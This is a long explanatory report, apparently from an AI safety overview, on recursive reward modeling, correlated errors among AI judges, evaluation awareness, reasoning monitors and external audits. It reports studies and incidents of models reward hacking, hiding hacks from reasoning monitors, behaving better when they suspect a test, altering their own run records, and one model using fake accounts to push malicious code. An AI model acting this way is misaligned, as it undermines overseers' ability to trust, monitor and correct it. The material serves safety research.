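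The assistants' jobs must cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the plot comes from an existing book, the author can copy one without penalty. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the division leaves out.

They describe the gain in the same logical notation that Irving and colleagues used for debate. With a person as the only evaluator, the agent has to find a behavior *x* that the person approves:

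∃*x* φ(*x*)

With an assistant, the author proposes *x*, the assistant responds with *y*, and the person judges *x* in the light of *y*:

∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*)

As with longer debates, each further level of assistants adds a quantifier and can in principle handle harder problems.

The ∀ means that a good novel must survive every response, so the assistant has to look for the most damaging one. If the assistant chooses whatever response helps the novel win approval, the formula becomes ∃*x* ∃*y* φ(*x*, *y*), and a novel with a plot hole passes as long as some summary leaves the hole out. Two agents with the same goal are equivalent to one agent that submits both the novel and the summary, so the person gains no check on the novel.

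### Where the agents are separate and where they are not

Recursive reward modeling separates the evaluator from the agent in several ways. The reward model is trained separately from the policy, so developers can test it on held-out human judgments before relying on its scores. When assistants help evaluate a novel by summarizing it, their rewards depend on the quality of the summaries, regardless of what happens to the novel.

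People can also give feedback on situations the agent has never been in, which is a form of decoupled feedback. For example, they could describe an email that an office assistant should never send and mark it as unacceptable. An agent that plans ahead using the reward model could then avoid sending such an email without having tried it. Leike and colleagues expect realistic simulations of unvisited situations to be hard to generate, and think descriptions in ordinary language may be more practical.

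But the same paper suggests giving up some of this separation. It says that training all the agents jointly might make more sense in practice, and that they may share parameters or even be copies of one agent playing different roles. This makes sense because an assistant that has seen only an early author's clumsy drafts may be useless on a later author's polished ones. The drawback is that an author and an assistant with the same parameters will tend to overlook the same things, since putting them in opposing roles gives them different incentives but not different knowledge.

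### Frozen reward models and updated ones

Like the tampering detector in REALab, a reward model can be accurate until an agent starts optimizing against it. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment with Atari games by Ibarz and others. The researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising, while its actual game score fell sharply.

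Language models also learn to exploit the reward models that score them. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model learning mathematics from a reward model's scores began to append a different problem to its answers. The reward model evaluated the appended problem and gave perfect scores, while accuracy on real tests fell almost to zero. When the reward depended partly on the share of correct steps, the model split simple operations into many tiny steps, all of them correct.

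The obvious remedy is to keep updating the reward model with new feedback on what the agent now does. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds. In each round they collected new preferences, retrained a small reward model and trained a small language model against it. The preferences came from a much larger reward model instead of human raters. The gap between high scores and real quality shrank from round to round, especially when they kept the preferences from all earlier rounds. Some of the gap remained after four rounds, and for most variants the gains faded after the third.

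*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* reports that retraining a reward model on the tricks a policy had discovered did not stop the hacking, although the new reward model was about as accurate on its test set as the old one (78.6% and 78.5%). A separate, growing list of penalties worked better, but it can only penalize a trick after the trick has appeared.

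Updating the reward model also gives the policy some control over the data its evaluator learns from. An agent that writes only thrillers will get feedback only on thrillers, so the reward model won't learn to judge anything else. If a manipulative opening chapter wins over the human reader, the updated reward model will learn to reward such openings too. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) notes an extreme case, in which the observed reward includes a bonus for hacking. A reward model that kept learning from every observation would learn the bonus. Freezing the reward model avoided this, but in one run the policy then exploited the frozen model's errors.

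*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that would rule out such influence. A learning process is unriggable if the agent cannot steer it toward a reward function that is easier to satisfy. For example, a household robot that may ask either of two housemates for its chores breaks this condition if it always asks the more lenient one. A process is uninfluenceable if it consists of learning facts about the environment that the agent's actions cannot change.

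A partial solution is to let the policy supply examples but not labels. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematics, using a program that compares final answers with a reference. The program recognized only 63% of correct answers, because it could not read unusual formats, but 96% of the answers it accepted were correct. The researchers therefore used accepted answers as good examples for the reward model, and had another model rewrite correct solutions into wrong ones as bad examples. Training collapsed after about 120 steps with a fixed reward model, but not with the updated one. The method needs a reference answer, so it can't be used for tasks like writing a novel.

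*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys these methods and warns that without such an anchor, a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle on hacks that are merely harder to see.

### Three reviewers with one blind spot

A person could ask several assistants, since any one of them may miss a flaw. As with juries and majority votes, this helps only if the assistants tend to miss different flaws.

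Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, all three miss a given flaw with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so 1 flaw in 1,000 gets through. Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot that covers 5% of all flaws, so all three miss every flaw in it. Each reviewer also misses about one in 19 of the remaining flaws, but all three almost never miss the same one. About 50 flaws in 1,000 now get through, although each reviewer still misses only 10%. Adding a hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot would still let about 5% of flaws through.

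A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss. If *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In the example ρ is 0.47, so the three reviewers are worth about one and a half.

Real panels of language models look much like this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. People may reasonably disagree about some of those 51 items, because Kohli deliberately included many items that had divided the human annotators.

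*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared weaker and stronger judges on pairs of answers. The table shows its results on 400 pairs beside Kohli's.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
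| Six leading models and five small open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models came from three companies and were right 91–93% of the time, but they tended to make mistakes together. Using judges from different companies hardly helped, since leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for models from Google alone. Mixing strong and weak judges added much more independent information but did not always improve the verdicts. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three leading models.

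Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions and found that their errors were correlated too.

### Judges that favor their own kind

When the evaluator is a copy of the agent or a related model, a shared blind spot can also raise the agent's score. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how this happens without favoritism. A judge with no answer key marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Judges in the study therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own family.

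*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how a model's similarity to its judge affects the marks it receives, using 9 judges and 39 models. The models answered difficult questions in their own words, and each judge marked the answers from its own knowledge. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and how similar its mistakes were to the judge's. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

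A judge's bias toward its own writing is harder to establish because its answer may actually be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. One way to test for bias is to compare the judge's verdicts on its own answers with others' verdicts on the same answers. On that measure, *UDA* (2025) found that some models overrated themselves by as much as 90% on one benchmark, while others underrated themselves by as much as 38%. Self-preference is common but not universal, so developers have to measure it in the judge they plan to use.

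A judge can even favor models trained on its own answers or those of a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small student models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had those three models judge the students. They measured bias by how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gave its student 60% and Gemini gave it 40%, GPT-4o's figure would be 20% above the average of 50%. The bias averaged 24–28% for GPT-4o and Gemini, but was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. It fell as the judge and the source of the data became less closely related, from 19.3% when one had been built from the other to 8.9% for models of the same series and 2.8% for different series in one family.

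In recursive reward modeling, if A₁ writes some of the examples A₂ learns from and also helps evaluate A₂, part of A₂'s score may reflect its resemblance to A₁.

### Traits that pass through numbers and scores

People could inspect what one agent passes to the next, but they may not be able to see all of it. In experiments by Cloud and others, a model told to love cats wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained only on those lists came to prefer cats too. This effect is called subliminal learning.

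The effect may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it appeared when they trained a small add-on to the student model and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one test, a student said "wolf" in 50% of its answers when the opening instructions matched those from training and in 13% when there were none, compared with 9% before any training. They could not explain the original results with OpenAI's models because OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning procedure.

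An evaluator's scores can also pass a trait to the model being trained. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write invented syllables or numbers, which a judge scored. The judge had been told to love one animal, and it could influence the student only through its scores. In 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, animal and method, the student's preferences shifted measurably toward the judge's animal. The shifts were small, about a 7% change in the relative likelihood of two animals' names, and often too small to change the student's answers. But when the judge liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, that disposition did show up in some students' answers.

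Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. Choosing an unrelated evaluator may therefore block hidden preferences, though it does little about the mistakes that leading models share.

### A cheat that spreads among teammates

Agents can also influence one another without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions were to report impossible tasks and not to write code to suit the tests. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

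Some of the difference came from a sentence telling teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna, the main model tested, cheated 44% of the time when it was given that sentence but saw no cheat. Seeing one accepted cheat raised this to 96%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

These agents were teammates, not evaluators, so the results do not show that an assistant becomes more lenient after reading a cheat. In the one experiment with an AI reviewer, the reviewer was the same model as the workers and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test.

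In a chain of agents, the influence of an earlier cheat may depend on how much context the agents share. Among agents that went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting each assistant with a clean context may remove most of this influence, although nobody has tested it on evaluators.

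### Evaluators weaker than the agent

The recursion has to work even though each agent is more capable than the one evaluating it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how this capability gap affects four games between an overseer and a model trying to evade it in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven. The table shows their estimates of how often oversight would succeed against a model rated 400 points above its overseer.

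| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In three of the games, greater general ability helped overseers more than evaders. In the backdoor game it helped evaders more, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, though these were no harder to spot than weaker models' working backdoors.

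Engels and colleagues also worked out when a chain of overseers does better than a single one. Every step must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the final agent is 800 points above the first overseer, and the game gives overseers an advantage worth 600 points. A single overseer succeeds 24% of the time. With one agent in between, each step covers 400 points and succeeds 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 58% of the time. Four steps raise this to 68%, but with eight the small risks add up and it falls to 65%. If the game gives overseers no advantage, a single overseer succeeds only 1% of the time, and a chain does even worse.

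The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that an agent that passes one step is fully trustworthy in the next. Shared blind spots violate both assumptions. If an agent passes because it shares a blind spot with its overseer, it will still have that blind spot when it becomes an overseer.

### Whether errors accumulate

Leike and colleagues compare the argument for their scheme to a proof by induction. If the first agent is aligned, and each aligned agent helps produce another aligned agent, then all of them are aligned. They leave open whether small mistakes grow or shrink from one agent to the next.

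How much flaws build up across generations of agents depends on the share of inherited flaws each generation removes. In a simple model, each generation adds new flaws to 5% of an agent's behavior. If nobody corrects the old ones, the fifth agent has flaws in about 25% of its behavior. If each generation also removes 60% of the flaws it inherits, the total levels off at about 8%. No generation removes errors in a blind spot that they all share, so those errors keep growing even if everything else improves.

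There is evidence that errors persist. Wolf and colleagues found that a policy continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization, while starting each round from the original model was more robust. The person also does a smaller share of the work with each added level, so someone outside the chain is less likely to notice a shared mistake.

Errors may be dampened because evaluators can learn to look for them. Leike and colleagues suggest using ensembles of agents, and training agents to find one another's mistakes, as opponents do in debate. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained one model to exploit a frozen reward model and another to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. An auditor trained in one domain helped to suppress exploits in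 others. A student model can also overcome its teacher's mistakes. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, and the strong models improved more when the two differed more.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a group of weaker overseers kept a stronger agent's violations close to a chosen limit of 10%. The guarantee assumes that someone observes after each step whether a violation occurred. Wolf and colleagues likewise had fresh judgments from a model that defined the right answer, and Hong and colleagues had reference solutions. In each case the correction came from outside the chain, so these results are weak evidence about how agents would perform with only one another to consult.

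Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. For the novel, a person could read a few full drafts without the assistants and compare verdicts. This takes a lot of work but is possible. It is much harder for tasks that no person can evaluate unaided, which are the tasks the recursion is meant for.

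## Tests a model can recognize and monitors that read its reasoning

Developers predict how a model will behave after release by examining what it does and writes in test situations. Once the model is in use, a monitor, often another language model, may read its actions and the reasoning it wrote while planning them. Both methods rely on the evaluated model's own output, so the model can influence the result without tampering with the evaluator's software. It may behave better in a test it recognizes than it would elsewhere. Its written reasoning may also stop reflecting how it chooses its actions, in which case the monitor would learn little from reading it, even though the text is authentic.

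### How often models suspect a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, one test examined the alignment of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 (whether it behaves as its developers intend). In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

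To judge whether Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real work, we have to compare how often it raises the possibility of being tested in each. If it also did so in 95% of real tasks, its suspicions would hardly help it distinguish the two. If it did so in only 5% of them, it could behave differently in nearly every test and very few real tasks.

Anthropic's own November 2026 figure for the same model is lower, but it measures something narrower. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator used tools that read the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text, to review transcripts of automated tests. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored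 6 or more, compared with 32–36% for three earlier Claude models.

OpenAI also reports that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Counting how often a model mentions tests can be misleading. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, mentioned them about 30% more often than its predecessor. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, attributes this mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, with little change in how the model reasoned about tests. Mythos Preview's activations indicated that it privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts.

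### Whether suspicion changes behavior

A model could recognize every test and still behave exactly as it does elsewhere, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic asks for this behavior but allows the model to say that it suspects a test.

Suppose a model cheats at a rate *t* when it believes it is in a test and at a rate *u* otherwise. If it recognizes a fraction *r* of tests and never mistakes real work for a test, the developer observes a cheating rate of

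*r* · *t* + (1 − *r*) · *u*

The test understates the real rate by *r*(*u* − *t*). If *u* equals *t*, the error is zero no matter how many tests the model recognizes. A developer therefore needs to know both how often the model recognizes tests and how much its behavior changes when it does.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) estimates how much models change their behavior when told they are being tested. Each model received a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, and in some runs an extra line at the start of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The line reduced the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's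 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

If noticing a test had the same effect as this line, and Fable 5.2 noticed nine tests in ten, a developer would measure a cheating rate of 9.7% when the true rate was 34%. Under the same assumptions, the developer would measure 53.4% for Fable 5.1 when the true rate was 57%.

The experiment tested the effect of telling a model about a test, though, rather than letting it notice one. The added line may also have hinted that honesty mattered more than the score. peralice chose this line because it had been the most revealing of several in earlier tests, and calls the work tentative.

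Another of peralice's results suggests that tests with planted temptations can make a model look more honest than it is. On a benchmark of such tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grader had accidental flaws, and peralice's impression is that the two models lie and exploit weak graders about equally often.

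Researchers can also change what a model believes without changing the prompt. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looks for signs of unspoken test awareness in a model's activations and then suppresses them. Mythos Preview behaved slightly worse when this was done. This is more direct evidence that test awareness affects behavior, although suppressing activations may also disturb other parts of the model's thinking.

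In a comment on Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic published little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The direction is not obvious, because believing a situation is unreal can also make a model less careful.

An incident at AISI in July 2026 illustrates this. The institute asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but left the model's internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

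Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A model's stated belief that nothing is real may therefore be a poor explanation of its behavior. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

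Good behavior is harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these investigations, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the evaluation explains the difference. A test that the models may recognize cannot, by itself, show which explanation is correct.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

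Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and that text can expose a plan that their actions alone would not. Training can easily damage this source of information, as Google saw when it penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the incident to explain why Google does not penalize its models' written reasoning.

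According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of terms related to reward hacking fell by 61% during the run. Features of its solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model hacked 100 times in some period at the start of training, and the number of hacks grew in line with those features.

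| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it does not mention | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Hacking rose by 26%, but a monitor that caught every hack mentioned in the model's reasoning and no others would report a fall of about 10%. Someone who counted only suspicious words would think hacking had fallen by more than half.

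Google found this in a small existing run that was not part of any production model. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure caused the decline. A single pair of runs is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

### Keeping the monitor out of training

The penalty failed because a model can avoid it either by no longer hacking or by no longer mentioning the hack. Suppose a successful solution gets a reward of 1, an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, and a hack always succeeds. If the developer subtracts 0.8 whenever the reasoning mentions a hack, the average reward is 0.4 for an honest attempt, 0.2 for a hack the model mentions, and 1 for a hack it doesn't mention. A larger penalty lowers only the reward for hacks the model mentions.

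The resulting rule is not to train on any signal that a developer wants to use for monitoring. The tampering detector in REALab failed for the same reason once its output became part of the reward. Under this rule, a developer who reads a model's plan to cheat has to leave the reasoning unpunished, but can fix the grader or task that rewarded cheating.

Even then, the monitor can influence which behavior survives. If a developer repairs only the tasks in which the model's reasoning mentions a hack, training continues to reward hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention. The repairs are still worth making, but the drop in the number of hacks the monitor flags exaggerates the improvement.

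Choosing between finished models creates a similar problem. Suppose two candidates each hack on 10% of tasks, but one mentions 90% of its hacks in its reasoning and the other only half. A monitor that reads their reasoning reports rates of 9% and 5%. A developer who releases the model with the lower rate has selected the one that is harder to monitor, even without using the monitor in a reward. Repeating this over several generations could have much the same effect as a penalty.

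Penalties on the final answer may also affect the reasoning. The same network writes both, so if training teaches it not to discuss shortcuts in the answer, it may discuss them less in the reasoning too. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to compare such pressures by measuring which parts of training make a trait more common.

A monitor is useless if its findings never affect any decision, so developers cannot entirely avoid selection. They can limit it by holding a second monitor in reserve and consulting it rarely, as researchers keep a test set separate from their training data. Each decision based on the reserve monitor makes it a little less independent.

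Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, use a monitor during training but do not penalize the hacks it detects. When the monitor detects a hack, their method confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, which the researchers remove after training. In their experiments, this also removed hacks the monitor could not detect, while the model still learned the intended task. They used small models and simple monitors, so the method is promising but far from established for leading systems.

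### What the reasoning can leave out

Written reasoning can lose its value to monitors even if developers never train on it. It is most informative when a model has to write out its working to solve a problem, and models need to do so less than before. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Models that AISI had tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes.

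Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models use this ability. Developers can overlook it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than all current models on a benchmark of control over written reasoning, and that the benchmark did not exist when Google released the model.

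A model's reasoning can also change when the model has been told about a monitor or detects one. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less when told they were being monitored, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one test that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might erode. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the relevant properties were weakening faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

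### Evidence from outside the test and the transcript

More realistic tests give a model less reason to suspect that it is being tested. AIAIAI.FYI advises developers to supply realistic data and tool responses, since inconsistencies can reveal a test. But to find out whether the realism worked, the developer has to examine the model's reasoning or activations, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Realism can also be dangerous. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 had real internet access and targeted real people. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard.

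Evidence from deployment avoids the problem of a recognizable test because the work is real. OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor their models during internal use. But the evidence still consists of what the model chose to do, and the most dangerous situations may be too rare to appear in it. When they do appear, the harm may already have happened. A monitor that the model knows about can also still affect its behavior during real work.

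Records kept outside the model help because a model's own account is unreliable. AISI found that most of the models it had caught cheating would not admit it. The agent must also be unable to edit the records. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter records of their own runs, although their reasoning in those cases remained transparent.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how searches of stored transcripts found four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, where Anthropic later found the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about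 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

A web address in a transcript is useful evidence because it does not depend on whether the model thought the exercise was real. But the search used Claude to review Claude's behavior, so the reviewer may have shared the blind spots of the models it was checking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents like these.

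Activations can provide evidence that a model does not put into words. In tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model was sometimes aware of being evaluated without saying so in its text. The activations also indicated that the model recognized some of its reckless actions as transgressions while taking them. Anthropic could not have distinguished these actions from innocent mistakes by looking at behavior alone.

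But activations also come from the model, and people have to interpret them. A pattern that researchers label as awareness of a test might partly represent something related, such as fiction or an unusual request. Behavior is easier to interpret, since an agent either broke into a system or did not, but it reveals less about why. The two kinds of evidence are most useful together. For instance, if a model writes that its targets are simulated, its activations can help show whether it believes that.

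Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Penalizing a model for activations that indicate this awareness would be a poor remedy, because training could change the activations without removing the awareness. The rule against using monitors in training therefore applies to activations as much as to written reasoning. A developer who follows this rule still controls whether outside reviewers can inspect the activations or the reasoning.

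## External audits: who controls what the auditor sees

Outside auditors get most of their information from the company whose AI systems they examine, even though they don't work for it. The company decides which models to open for testing, which records to hand over and which employees may talk to the auditor. It may also decide what the auditor can publish, and it often pays for the audit. If the auditor were truly separate, the company could change what the auditor learns only by becoming safer or less safe. These decisions give the company other ways to change it, even if nobody there lies.

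The outsiders who read an auditor's conclusions and use them to judge the company are evaluators too. The company can therefore affect both the evidence the auditor sees and the evidence that reaches the public. Many recent examples involve Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models.

### What the company controls

An auditor's access determines which system the audit assesses. If a company's employees use a stronger model than its customers do, an auditor who tests the customers' version learns little about the risks inside the company.

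The choice of documents can mislead an auditor even if every document is genuine. Suppose a company tests its monitor twice with 100 planted attacks each time, and the monitor misses 12 in one test and 2 in the other. An auditor who receives only the better result will estimate a failure rate of 2% instead of the combined 7%. A complete list of the company's tests would let the auditor notice that a result is missing.

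Having to hand over records can also help, even before an auditor reads them. While assembling material to share with METR, Anthropic came across the transcripts that its first search for break-ins had missed.

An auditor with less time can check less, and an audit that finishes after a release cannot affect it. An audit's conclusions also go out of date. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models the company had on July 15, and METR published its first review of the report on October 20, more than three months after that cutoff.

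A company that writes the claims an auditor checks also shapes what the audit examines. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument concerned full automation. METR objected that AI could substantially speed up AI research before automating all of it, and that this could also contribute to the danger. An auditor who checked only the written claim would have missed this possibility.

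Companies that can veto publication can distort the public record without changing any review. Suppose auditors write 100 reviews, half of them unfavorable, and companies block half of the unfavorable ones. Readers then see 50 favorable reviews and 25 unfavorable ones, so two-thirds of the published reviews are favorable. If auditors may at least announce that a company has blocked a review, readers can allow for the missing 25.

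### From queries to staff interviews

In 2024, most outside testers could only send a model prompts and read its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was not enough. Queries can show that a model does something harmful, but finding no harmful answers is poor evidence that it never will. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 100,000, an auditor who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

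An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt push the model toward a harmful answer. They can also retrain a copy to find out whether the model has abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documentation, training data and the developer's own test results, because these help auditors decide where to look.

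| Access | What an auditor can detect | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Harmful behavior in the situations the auditor tries | Rare triggers, and behavior that a model shows only outside tests |
| Weights and activations | Inputs that cause harm, hidden abilities, signs of unspoken awareness of a test | How the model came to behave this way and how the company uses it |
| Training records | Rewards for cheating, penalties on written reasoning, test questions in the training data | Decisions that nobody recorded |
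| Staff and procedures | Safety rules that employees ignore, alerts that nobody reads | Whatever the staff don't know or won't reveal |

The case for giving auditors more than query access has grown stronger since 2024. Models now often recognize when they are being tested, so good answers to an auditor's queries are weaker evidence than they were. Training records matter too. Google accidentally penalized written reasoning during training, and an auditor who only queried the resulting model would not have learned of it.

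An auditor who has a model's weights but not the company's records can still miss important facts about the company's equipment. For example, the company might have connected its test environment to the real internet, as happened in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, and the auditor could study the model's activations for months without finding out.

METR's access to Anthropic has grown. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal material and written answers, and let METR interview staff. When METR reviewed a later report in March 2026, it could read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). In these reviews, METR mostly examined what Anthropic had prepared or what METR had thought to ask for.

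The arrangement changed in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), describes a team of six with nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Someone who can search a company's systems depends less on the documents it chooses to share, because they can find records that nobody offered them.

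### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same verdict on very different evidence, and a reader can't see this from the verdicts alone. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* to show this difference. Contributors came from universities, policy institutes and organizations that evaluate AI, including METR.

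| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses particular systems | The best existing practice, recommended as a baseline for all leading developers |
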